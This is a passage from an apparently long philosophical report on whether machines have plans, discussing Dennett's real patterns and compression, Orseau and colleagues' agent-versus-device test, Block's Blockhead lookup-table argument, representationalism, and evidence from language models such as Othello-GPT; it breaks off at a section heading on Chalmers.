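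The opposite case is more awkward for Dennett. Suppose the robot that computes its routes moves onto a wet floor and slides so much that the ascription predicts only 40 per cent of its steps. Over 100 steps the ascription saves about 8 bits, far less than the 40 it takes to state the plan. The pattern has gone, although the robot still computes its routes as before.

McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that how well a pattern compresses data depends partly on the noise, which has its own causes. By changing those causes, an experimenter could make a pattern produced by a real structure compress the data less well than a spurious pattern does. McAllister concludes that compression can't distinguish patterns that correspond to structures in the world from those that don't, and that all patterns have an equal claim to being real.

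That is a serious objection to inferring a mechanism from a compact description. It is a weaker objection to Dennett, who allows that very different processes can produce the same pattern. To answer the wet-floor case, he also needs to say that 100 bad steps are too small a sample. Frankish describes theories like Dennett's as about dispositions across a wide range of situations, and the robot would still head for the door wherever the floor was dry.

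### Two interpreters, both right

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown uses a more complicated one that also predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. If both patterns are real, both men will make money. Brown says that his pattern is more real, and Jones points out that he is getting just as rich with less work.

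Brown and Jones then interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires broadly agree, but they idealise her in different ways and sometimes make different predictions. In the most extreme case, Brown predicts that she will take her own life and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, Jones can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett allows that many interpretations are wrong, and that in many cases one of two rivals will eventually prove better. But he thinks two compact, reliable interpretations could remain equally good indefinitely, with no deeper fact that makes one of them the true account of her.

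Jones says that the warehouse robot plans to take the shortest route, and Brown says that it plans to avoid busy aisles. Each ascription takes 40 bits to state and correctly predicts 90 of 100 steps. Both are right on 80 steps, and each alone is right on ten of the other 20. Each therefore saves 97 bits. An observer who used both would save slightly more over 100 steps and much more over 1,000, because disagreements between them show where to be unsure. That observer would still have no reason to call either plan the robot's real one.

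Dennett concedes that a close enough look inside Ella in the moments before she acts would favour Brown over Jones. But he thinks this late evidence no more refutes Jones than the failed prediction does, because looking that closely means leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Both interpreters had already agreed to ignore such details in return for easier predictions, knowing they would sometimes be wrong.

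A realist like Fodor would say that the two men were disagreeing about the inner facts. On this view, if the programmer finds that the robot compares the lengths of routes and has no information about busy aisles, Jones is right about the plan, and Brown has found a useful regularity that has some other source.

Dennett's position is stronger than it first looks, because a lasting tie is hard to reconcile with the simplest realist account. If the robot computed shortest routes and a loose wheel threw it off at random, Brown couldn't keep predicting where it would end up on those steps. His predictions would fall behind, and behaviour alone would break the tie. Dennett says that lasting indeterminacy is possible if Fodor's account is *not* the right explanation of why the pattern is visible. So on Dennett's view too, a mechanism that matched one interpretation, with only random noise added,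 would remove the tie.

The two sides still disagree when the interference is orderly. If the floor slopes gently towards the quiet aisles and pulls the robot off its computed route, Brown's predictions can stay as good as Jones's indefinitely. The realist says only Jones has identified the plan, while Dennett holds that both patterns are in the behaviour and the choice between them is practical.

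### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system, using only its inputs and outputs. A device hypothesis is a rule that takes the history so far and gives probabilities for the next output. An agent hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will usually choose an action that is best for reaching it. They average the probabilities that all the device hypotheses give to the observed behaviour, weighting each hypothesis by how plausible it was beforehand, and do the same for the agents. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives

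P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where the two Ms are those averages.

This is closely related to compression, because an ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for data to which a description assigns probability p. The more probable hypothesis gives the shorter message.

The test case is a triangle that moves around a simulated grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and occasionally makes a mistake. The table converts three of the results into bits and also shows the number of bits needed to list every step, at 2 bits per step.

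| Path | Full list | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 50 | 26 | 54 |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a slow route, 66 steps | 132 | 121 | 104 |
| Moving at random, 100 steps | 200 | 204 | 208 |

The circling triangle is clearly a device. The triangle that reaches the blue balloon counts as an agent, even though the fastest route took only 36 steps. Both descriptions of its path are shorter than the full list, so each captures a real pattern by Dennett's criterion. Neither kind of description is shorter than the full list for the random path, which resembles the picture with half its dots as noise.

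The result also depends on which hypotheses are available. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If agents could have only one goal, the device description was shorter. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent description took less than half as many bits as the device description.

The calculation doesn't show how the system chooses its moves. The observer works out the value of every move from every position to find out what an agent would do. This means the observer does the looking ahead, and the triangle might be following a table of directions. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence, and say that the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching through possible continuations, invites the intentional stance although it is "entirely reactive". A mechanical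 description of the network requires a huge list of numbers, while saying that it wants to win takes only a few words.

They also leave out the programmer's design stance, and their agents have goals but no particular plans. Two equally short routes to a balloon fit the same hypothesis equally well, so the calculation can't determine which one the system had settled on.

Orseau and colleagues describe whether a system is an agent or a device as relative to the observer, because the answer depends on the observer's prior probabilities. Suppose the device hypotheses include every possible program, with shorter programs more probable. Some of these programs work out how to achieve a goal and then do it. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of bits more than describing it as an agent, however long it is observed. The observer can penalise programs that take a long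 time to run, but if the penalty doesn't count agents' planning calculations, almost anything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising agent descriptions to compensate.

### Does the data include what happens inside?

In his criterion, Dennett refers only to "some data" and doesn't specify whether the data about a chess program are just its moves or also include the activity that produces them.

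In *Get Real*, Dennett says internal behaviour is admissible as evidence, because "the skin is not that important as a boundary". If scientists could read a shopping list in someone's brain, an entry for cigarettes would have the same evidential status as one on a scrap of paper. He compares this to confirming that the CIA had a certain motive by discovering what its officers believed and wanted.

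But he limits which inner differences matter, as in the parable of Ruth and Sally. He says that differences in two people's joke-getting machinery don't justify ascribing different beliefs to them if those differences would never show in their outward behaviour. In this report's terms, he treats inner activity as evidentially but not constitutively relevant.

Dropping that limit and applying the compression criterion to moves and inner activity together wouldn't make it any easier to overrule an ascription. The criterion requires only that a description be shorter than the complete list, and the robot's plan still saves 97 bits on the part of the list that records its steps, whatever the rest contains.

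However, the larger record could support the ascription. If the programmer found activity that represented the loading door whenever the robot set off towards it, the plan would help predict both that activity and the steps. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a similar asymmetry for belief, in which an explicit representation is perhaps sufficient but not necessary on the intentional-stance view.

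Another option is to include the internal states in the interpretation. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) does this for machines whose outputs depend on an internal state. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters.) The interpreter treats the internal states as probabilistic beliefs, which must remain consistent with one another as the machine receives new inputs. The machine's outputs must also be the best actions given those beliefs and a goal. These conditions on the internal states are stricter than those of Orseau and colleagues, but they still don't require lookahead, because a machine could have the best action for each belief stored in advance.

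Evidence about mechanism can overrule a plan only if a description must be more economical than its rivals, as well as the full list, to count as real. McAllister summarises a test of this kind, proposed by the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, in which a pattern is real only if it supports predictions and no more economical pattern could support the same ones. Suppose the programmer finds that the robot runs on a set of local habits that take 60 bits to state and predict 99 per cent of its steps. Describing 100 steps, with corrections, then takes about 70 bits, against 103 using the plan. The plan is therefore not real on this test, although both patterns are real on Dennett's. McAllister objects that Ladyman and Ross give no reason why only one pattern in a set of data should correspond to anything in the world.

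The test also depends on whether we count the length of a description or the calculation needed to use it. The rule of the Game of Life is far shorter than any account of chess strategy, but it takes trillions of calculations to get a chess move out of it. Dennett grants that the physical and design stances are more accurate, but he thinks the extra accuracy usually takes too much calculation to be worthwhile. If we count calculation, a fuller account of the mechanism can be more accurate than the plan and still fail to replace it.

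## Does the Blockhead argument show that inner workings can overrule behaviour?

On both readings of Dennett, two systems that would behave alike in every possible situation have the same plans. The philosopher Ned Block attacked a similar claim about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued that a machine could match an intelligent being in everything it does and would do, and that we could still learn from its information processing that it had no intelligence at all. He called this doctrine psychologism. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, not the cleverness that some people have more of than others.

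### From passing a test to having a capacity

Block started from the Turing Test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Defining intelligence as passing this test is problematic because a machine might pass by luck or fail for an irrelevant reason, and because the judges may be easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father". His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

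Block therefore removed the judge from the definition. He granted for the sake of argument that behaviourists could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning minds, and considered the proposal that intelligence is a disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. This is still too strict, because an intelligent person may be paralysed or may want to look stupid. Both people keep the capacity to reply sensibly, so Block replaced the disposition with a capacity. On his neo-Turing Test conception, intelligence is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks.

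The change protects the behaviourist from the usual objections. A desire for ice cream can't simply be a disposition to grab it, because whether people grab it also depends on their other beliefs and desires. Someone can also pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. To refute the improved conception, Block needed an example of such a pretender.

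### A machine that looks up its replies

Block's thought experiment starts with every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, taking turns of one sentence each. The number of these conversations is enormous but finite. A huge team of programmers picks out the ones in which the second party always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. To keep the replies consistent, they imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

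When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block called this machine a string-searcher. He also described a tree-searcher, for which the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, one reply to each possible response to that, and so on. The judge's remarks determine the path through the tree. Philosophers later nicknamed the machine Blockhead.

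Block's argument runs as follows:

1. If the neo-Turing Test conception is correct, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks is intelligent.
2. Blockhead could exist, at least as a matter of logic, and it would have that capacity.
3. Blockhead would not be intelligent.
4. The capacity is therefore not enough for intelligence, and the neo-Turing Test conception is false.
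5. An intelligent being could have the same capacity through different processing. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on how the system produces it, as psychologism holds.

Block conceded that he had not quite shown that the machine could match a particular person. But he thought it would make no essential difference if the programmers used a theory of Aunt Bertha's psychology to work out exactly what she would say.

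The argument depends mostly on the third step. Block wrote that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of that pun. He compared it with a two-way radio, which also emits sensible replies that someone else thought up. But unlike the person at the other end of a radio, who has to hear the questions, Blockhead's programmers need not be present during the conversation. Nobody outside the machine is choosing its replies, so Blockhead is harder for Dennett to dismiss than the remote-controlled puppets in Stich's objection.

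The argument doesn't depend on typing either. Block imagined Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and pass on pictures made of black and white dots. A being with such eyes could still be intelligent, but it could receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time. If its other senses are similar, programmers could in principle list every sequence of sensory input it might receive and store a bodily response to each. A robot could then behave like a person by looking up its responses in a table.

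### Martians and grandmasters

Psychologism doesn't imply that only beings who think as humans do are intelligent, though it can look like a prejudice in favour of human brains. Block answered this objection with another story about Martians. They trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as we do, but psychologists on both planets discover that the two species' minds work differently. One species might reason directly in the sentences it speaks, while the other translates them into an artificial language that makes reasoning easier. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. The example suggests that more than one kind of processing can produce intelligent behaviour, and Blockhead shows only that at least one kind can't.

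Block also faced the complaint that he was giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He replied with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking Black against one and White against the other. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move and plays it against the second, then plays the second's answer against the first. He looks like a genius, but he got the method from a comic book. We already accept that learning how Jones chose his moves changes what we can infer about him from them, so Block thought his verdict on the machine fit our ordinary concept of intelligence.

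If the first grandmaster says that Jones is planning to trap her bishop, she has credited a real plan to the wrong player. Someone would make the same mistake by crediting the chess machine with the plans of the person hidden in its cabinet.

Block argued in a footnote that Blockhead's lack of intelligence doesn't depend on its replies being borrowed from programmers. Even if a cosmic accident had produced the same tape and no programmer had ever thought of any of the replies, he wrote, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would still be of the most elementary sort. Without this footnote, the argument might have shown only that the origin of a system's replies matters, rather than its inner workings.

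Block admitted that he couldn't say much about what Blockhead's processing lacks. He called the missing quality "richness" and suggested that it might involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He argued that he needed only a clear counterexample to refute a definition. If someone's definition of life counted paper clips as alive, we could reject it without having a better one. That is a fair defence of his argument against the neo-Turing Test conception, but it gives us little guidance about systems that are neither lookup tables nor people.

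Block was also unsure what to say if humans turned out to work like Blockhead. If the word "intelligence" refers to whatever processing humans use, he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent. He was content to rely on the evidence from cognitive psychology that we don't work that way.

### Too many conversations

Another objection is that Blockhead is impossibly large. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's test would contain a hundred. The number of possible conversations is then

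(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A tree-searcher needs less, because it stores only one reply to each remark. If the judge types fifty of the hundred sentences, the tree has about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, which is still hopeless.

Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. He couldn't see what experiment would support the neo-Turing Test conception, so he took it to be a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a coherent counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind. He added that if matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head. A machine with a smaller set of trees might even be practical. It could use the 850 words of Basic English and some of Weizenbaum's tricks, and it would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored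 and ramble.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, thinks that Block was too optimistic about the tricks. He estimates that a judge limited to 500 characters at a time and mostly common words would still have about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at each turn. For comparison, the volume of the observable universe is about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any particle. Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*, considered the physical limits. As he explained in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), space and time can hold and transmit only so much information, so a memorising machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds. Dennett had argued less precisely, in *Can Machines Think?* (1985), that people underestimate what the test demands by orders of magnitude.

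Blockhead's impossibility in practice affects what Block's example implies about real machines, though it doesn't refute him. If no table could keep up a conversation for a minute, a machine that converses well for an hour must be doing something other than looking up replies in a table. Its behaviour is then good evidence about its inner workings, even if intelligence consists partly in those workings. McDermott notes that Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing on similar grounds, arguing that he never meant to define thinking and needed only the claim that machines which pass the test in the actual world think.

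### Dennett's amendment

Dennett gave a more ambitious response in 1978, as the respondent to an earlier version of Block's paper at a conference. He objected that Blockhead did not threaten the view of intelligence common in AI research. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described the task of intelligence as avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. If one more step takes ten times the resources, three more take a thousand times. On the amended conception, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly in a way that avoids such an explosion. Block reports that Dennett told him he held this amended view.

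Dennett had good reason to want an amendment, because his criterion for belief, taken by itself, seems to count Blockhead as a believer. The description "She is teasing her nephew" would help a judge predict the machine's next few replies, and it is far shorter than any list of them. The pattern in the replies is therefore real by Dennett's standard, even though the mechanism that produces it is absurdly large.

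Block answered that anyone who accepts the amendment accepts psychologism, the view he was defending, even if the condition on inner processing is weak. Blockhead and an intelligent being could behave alike in every conversation, and the amended conception would count Blockhead as unintelligent because of how it finds its replies.

Dennett could avoid the concession by treating the condition as an empirical expectation. He argues that a competent brain must use compact representations, and he could likewise say that any physical system that converses well will in fact have avoided the combinatorial explosion. But he would then have to accept that Blockhead, if it existed, would be intelligent. If the condition is instead part of what intelligence is, Block is right that Dennett has accepted a form of psychologism. The condition would then also limit how far Dennett's parable of Mary, Ruth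 and Sally applies. In the parable, Sally produces the same outputs as Ruth by a different strategy, but she would no longer qualify as intelligent if that strategy were a lookup table.

Block also thought that the amendment failed to reliably separate Blockhead from humans. If "averts" means postponing the explosion long enough to be useful, a version of Blockhead might pass. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, humans might fail, because our own methods may work only on short problems.

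He then described machines that the amendment would let through. One predicts your behaviour by computing the paths of all the particles in your body, and another by computing the changes in your neurons. A third contains a description of your psychological mechanisms and deduces what you would say. These machines might solve the same equations over and over without any explosion, yet Block thought they were arguably not intelligent. He admitted he hadn't completed this part of the case, and it is less convincing than Blockhead. It is especially weak for plans. A machine that simulates a chess player's psychology would have to represent her thinking about a later capture and use that representation to work out her next move. It is hard to deny that the simulation looks ahead in some sense.

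### Does Blockhead really behave like a person?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Blockhead is unintelligent but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The example would then support a form of behaviourism, and Ben-Yami agrees with Wittgenstein that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

For this reply to work, Blockhead must behave differently from an intelligent speaker in some way that matters. Block had discussed the possibilities that a machine with an old tape has no information about recent events and that any such machine eventually runs out of tape. He replied that Robinson Crusoe would not know the news either, and that people also die. A behaviourist could add that speaking a language involves more than typing. A person who says that it is raining may also look out of the window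 and take an umbrella, whereas the typing machine's sentences have no connection with the weather. This is a reasonable objection to the typing machine, but it has much less force against Block's robot, which has a stored response to every pattern of light and sound and would take the umbrella too.

### Compiling Aunt Bertha

McDermott accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a table could behave like Aunt Bertha, but he questions whether it would be unintelligent. He suspects that the story about the programmers misleads us. If actors improvised Aunt Bertha's replies during the test, the judge would really be talking to the actors. If they prepared an answer to every possible remark one turn in advance, the judge would still be talking to them, with a delay. McDermott doesn't think lengthening the delay ever changes this, so he excludes tables filled in by thinking beings who imagined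 the conversations.

He then describes another way to make the table. Suppose someone has written a computational model of Aunt Bertha that has whatever mental states a program can have. The model runs in a loop, in which it reads a remark, updates its store of knowledge and replies. Programmers already use compilers that rewrite such loops to run faster without changing the results. McDermott's imaginary compiler adds a separate branch for each possible remark, works out in advance what the model would do in that branch, and stores the answer. It then does the same for every possible second remark, and so on to the end of the hour. McDermott proves that this process can turn the model into a list of "if" statements equivalent to Blockhead's table.

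None of these steps changes what the program would type. McDermott finds no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent, and concludes that the table has any mental states the model had. He thinks people reach the opposite conclusion because they picture a clerk who looks things up without understanding them. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had compared the machine to someone who can find square roots only by consulting a table. McDermott replies that the clerk corresponds to the lookup routine, and that Aunt Bertha should be compared with the table as a whole.

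The warning about the clerk is useful, but the argument from gradual change is weak. A long series of small changes can add up to a large one, even if no single step seems decisive. Also, unchanged output guarantees that the program has kept its mental states only if those states depend on behaviour alone, which is the point in dispute.

With plans, we can also say which step matters. Suppose the compiler starts from a chess program that compares the positions its moves would lead to. For each position on the board, the compiler runs this comparison once and stores the move that comes out best. The compiled program then makes that move without representing what comes later. McDermott describes a similar change in Aunt Bertha's store of knowledge, which the program no longer needs once that knowledge has shaped every possible reply.

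### A body run from Mars

Philosophers' reactions to such cases may depend on details unrelated to tables. Byrne (1998), in *Interpretivism*, discusses an example from Christopher Peacocke's 1983 book *Sense and Content*. A computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer stores a vast but finite list of statements about what a typical human would do, given any history and present stimulation, so the body behaves just as a human would. Peacocke concluded that the body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

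Byrne finds this verdict debatable. He points out that the Martians and the distance are distractions. If we shrink the computer to the size of a brain and put it inside the skull, our considered opinion of the body's mental life should stay the same. Moving the computer is a useful check on intuition, because anyone who becomes more willing to credit the body with a mind was probably reacting to the remote control. Those who still refuse must be objecting to the list itself, as Block does.

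Byrne uses the example to clarify a view he calls interpretivism, on which an ideal interpreter's judgements about what someone believes and desires are guaranteed to match the facts. An interpretivist can accept Peacocke's verdict by letting the interpreter know about the computer. The interpreter would then rely on more than behaviour, although Byrne thinks neither Dennett nor the philosopher Donald Davidson wanted her to look inside anyone's head.

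Byrne rejects interpretivism for other reasons. A walker glimpses a rabbit, gives no sign of having seen it and soon forgets it. An interpreter who knew only what the walker did would miss the belief, so she also has to know what he would have done, for instance if he had met a hunter. Plans raise the same problem. A chess program may form a plan to trap a bishop and never show it, because White moves the bishop away. But a lookup table lists what a system would do in every situation, so the interpreter can't tell from such a list whether she is interpreting a planner or a table of the planner's moves.

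Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, defends a version of interpretivism on which beliefs need not be discoverable. On this view, to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it. This leaves open whether facts about processing can make an interpretation inapt.

### A table of the planner's moves

Block's conclusion about intelligence doesn't automatically carry over to plans, so psychologism about plans needs its own example. If only systems with Block's kind of intelligence could plan, even an ordinary chess program that looked ahead to the bishop's capture would have no plan, because it can't hold a conversation.

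Suppose a chess program finds the bishop trap by working through the pawn move, the king move and the capture. Before the game, engineers run it on every position that could arise and store its choices in a table. They then discard the program and play from the table. When White's bishop takes the pawn on a7, the table gives pawn to b6, as the program would have done. The opponent might make any of the following claims.

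| Claim | If the right behaviour is enough for a plan | If psychologism about plans is true |
|---|---|---|
| The table will give the pawn move, then the king move, then the capture | True | True |
| If White guarded b7, the table would bring up another attacker | True | True |
| The table-player plans to win the bishop | True | False |
| The table-player calculated the capture before pushing the pawn | False | False |
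| The program that supplied the entry planned to win the bishop | True | True |

The first two claims are still true because the engineers copied the program's choices, including those for positions that never come up in this game. The claim about calculation is false on any view, because no such calculation took place during the game. The last claim attributes the plan to the system that worked out the moves, as we do with Jones and the grandmasters. It would be false if the table had arisen by accident. The two sides disagree only about whether the system now playing has a plan.

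The table may be a plan without the machine planning anything, just as a printed itinerary is a plan although the paper does no planning. The table resembles a plan because, as McDermott notes, such a tree is what game theorists call a pure strategy, which specifies what to do in every situation.

A player can move from memory and still have a plan. A chess master who has memorised the trap may push the pawn without calculating, but she knows what the push is for. In the table, the entry for the push isn't connected to the entry for the capture, so if the engineers erased the capture, the table would still give the pawn move. If they stopped the original program from representing the capture, it would lose its reason for pushing the pawn. The engineers could discover this difference by intervening on the two systems, but no opponent could find it by playing them.

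The size of the table is less of an obstacle in noughts and crosses than in conversation. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and a complete table of replies would fit in a small file. Dennett's amendment wouldn't exclude such a table, because the resources it needs stay manageable. The amendment might more readily exclude a chess program that really does look ahead. With thirty legal moves in each position, there are 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences of six moves to examine.

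Dennett's defenders can accept that such lookup tables plan, and Block's example gives them no independent reason to deny it. But if a system plans to win the bishop only when the prospect of capturing it helps cause the push, the engineers' report does overrule the ascription, even though every prediction based on the ascription remains correct.

This verdict applies to few of the systems researchers study. A network that has learned general rules about trapped bishops can apply them to new positions, whereas a lookup table can't handle a position it has no entry for. Block didn't say how much more than lookup a system needs, so his argument doesn't settle whether such a network plans.

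## Must a plan be represented inside the system that has it?

Block ruled out one way of producing intelligent behaviour but couldn't say what a system needs instead. Representationalists hold that a system has a plan only if some state inside it carries the plan's content and helps cause the behaviour that the plan explains. If a chess program plans to win the bishop on a7, some state in the program must represent the later capture and help cause the program to push its pawn.

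Jerry Fodor gave this view its best-known form. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) takes two conditions from his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. A mental representation must have causal powers, and its effects must follow the patterns of ordinary reasoning. Suppose a state that stood for the capture always made the chess program resign. The state would meet the first condition but not the second, because resigning makes no sense for a player who wants the bishop.

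Fodor also thought that these states have parts, as sentences do. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026), Fodor expected a thinking system to be able to form endlessly many thoughts and recombine their parts. A program that can represent a bishop taking a knight should then be able to represent a knight taking a bishop. Someone can hold that plans need inner representations without accepting that those representations are structured like sentences. For example, a robot that marks its destination on an internal map and steers by the mark represents where it is going, although the map isn't a sentence.

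### Why "because" seems to call for an inner state

When an opponent says that the program pushed its pawn because it was planning to take the bishop, she seems to be saying what caused the push. The capture can't be the cause, because it hasn't happened yet and may never happen. The cause must already have been present when the program moved. A representation of the capture could have been present then, so representationalists conclude that a true explanation of this kind refers to such a representation.

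This account can also distinguish acting on a plan from merely acting in line with it, a difference that is easy to miss from outside. A player might plan to trap the bishop and then push the b-pawn, as her plan calls for, but only to give her king more room. A representationalist can say that her representation of the bishop's capture played no part in causing that push.

Fodor also argued from the success of everyday psychology. As Shevlin explains the argument, ascribing beliefs and desires works so well because people really have them, as separate informational structures in the brain. Fodor saw no reason to think that this success is "obtained by cheating". But a single useful ascription is weak evidence for a matching inner state, as in the case of the program with the wandering queen. Fodor's argument depends on success across a very wide range of behaviour, and even then other kinds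 of machinery might explain such success.

### Causes that don't resemble the plan

Around 1990, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described a kind of explanation that weakens the causal argument. Suppose a sealed glass flask of boiling water cracks because particular molecules hit the glass hard enough to break it. It is also correct to say that the flask cracked because the water was boiling. The boiling made it almost certain that some molecules or other would hit hard enough, though it was not a separate impact on the glass. Jackson and Pettit called this a program explanation, because a computer program similarly ensures that certain things happen while the circuits physically cause them.

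A plan might explain the pawn push in the same way. It would ensure that something in the chess program caused the push, but that cause wouldn't have to represent a capture, just as a single molecule doesn't have to boil. The explanation would also imply that other circuits would have produced the push if these hadn't, which a description of the circuits leaves out.

However, the plan must actually ensure the push. The table-player uses a table of moves that engineers copied from a chess program. If its plan is just the set of moves it would make, the plan guarantees the push only in the sense that the push belongs to the set. The other moves do nothing to keep it there. In the flask, by contrast, the same heat drives all the molecules. Someone who believes in plans without representations therefore needs to find something in the system that connects the separate moves. A network's general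 rule about trapped bishops might connect them, even if nothing in the network represents a capture.

The causal argument therefore shows that a plan needs suitable causes inside the system, but not that those causes must represent anything. A representationalist can reply that the opponent went beyond "because" and said that the program pushed its pawn *in order to* take the bishop. But that can also be true of a system that doesn't represent the capture. Training may have strengthened the network's rule because pushes like this one led to captures in earlier games. The network would then push in order to win bishops in roughly the sense that hearts beat in order to circulate blood. Since nobody thinks hearts have plans, the representationalist has a good case that having a plan takes more than a history of useful effects.

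The representation may not have to be active when the system acts. Dennett observes that sensible agents often settle matters in advance. A dieter who keeps snacks out of the house may later go without one and never consider whether to have it. A navigator goes to sea with the hard trigonometry already worked out and printed in a book. Representationalists can accept both cases, because someone thought about the situation beforehand and that thought helped cause the later behaviour. The trained network is different if nothing in its training represented the capture before it happened.

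### Dennett the superficialist

In *Dennett's Unrealistic Psychology* (1994), the philosopher Georges Rey labelled Dennett's view "superficialism". Dennett accepted the label in *Get Real* and called Rey's position "hysterical realism". Rey's main subject was consciousness, but Dennett extended his reply to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs, desires and intentions.

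Dennett imagines a people who talk about "fatigues" as if they were things. They say too many fatigues spoil your aim, and their children ask where fatigues go at night. Visiting scientists could learn everything about why these people get tired without finding anything in the body to call a fatigue. Dennett thinks it would be silly to keep looking, because we already know enough to see that the word doesn't pick out a category a precise science could use.

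Dennett then compares water with dust. Chemists discovered what water is, and their discovery could show that some other clear liquid isn't water. No such discovery is possible for dust, because a chemically different powder behind the bookcases on another planet would still be dust. On Dennett's account, Rey thinks the concepts of folk psychology are like the concept of water. Dennett thinks many of them are meant to pick out a natural kind, as "water" does, but aren't good enough to do so.

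Even when a word refers to a natural kind, it may be unclear which one, because kinds can be nested. All the living things we have met are carbon-based, and carbon-based life is a natural kind. If "alive" referred to the narrowest kind that fitted its past use, it would be a mistake to call a Martian with a different chemistry alive. Dennett finds that unpersuasive. He concludes that either there is an undetectable fact about which kind we meant, or there is no such fact and we have to adopt a policy.

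The same could be true of planning. People sometimes plan by comparing the consequences of several options. This is one kind of lookahead, and lookahead is one way of producing flexible, goal-directed behaviour. People talked about plans long before anyone could tell these three apart inside a machine. A representationalist who says that "plan" refers to lookahead has to explain why it doesn't refer to flexible, goal-directed behaviour in general.

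But if we have to choose a policy, as Dennett's argument implies, we could reserve "plan" for systems with a lookahead mechanism, and he couldn't object that this was factually mistaken. He would have to show that the policy was bad, for example because it separated systems that we have good reason to treat alike.

### Do language models meet the test?

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide this into whether the models have robust internal representations of the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They argue that nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of these representations and dispositions.

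They think the models pass the first part, and their main example is Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained this small language model in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Using probes, they could then determine from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. To check that the model used this information, they edited the activity, and the model changed its predictions to match the altered board.

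This is good evidence that the model represents the current position, but a plan concerns later steps. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that Othello-GPT may simply follow a learned policy that maps the current board to the next move. They find no evidence that it uses its board representation to play out future moves. So even by representationalist standards, a system can contain a detailed model of its world without containing a plan.

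The second part of the test is needed because a system can be full of representations and still not count as a believer. Dennett gives the example of CYC, Douglas Lenat's project to write millions of propositions into a computer by hand and attach a program that draws inferences from them. CYC has more than enough explicit sentences to satisfy a representationalist, yet Dennett says few people would regard a theory of which sentences such a system contains as a theory of belief.

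Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about language models' dispositions mixed. Coding agents divide a task into subgoals, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a list of steps and follow it. But users set their goals, and a slight change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Another reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation.

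Instability is a problem for both sides. If a model's behaviour is too erratic, interpreting it as an agent explains little. If an internal state guides the model under one prompt but not under another, it may not play the role of a belief or an intention. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless expect representationalists to have an easier time, because behavioural evidence about the models is limited while researchers have perfect access to what happens inside. That is perhaps too optimistic, since researchers can read every number in a network but still have to work out what the numbers represent.

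### Chalmers on reading attitudes from mechanisms

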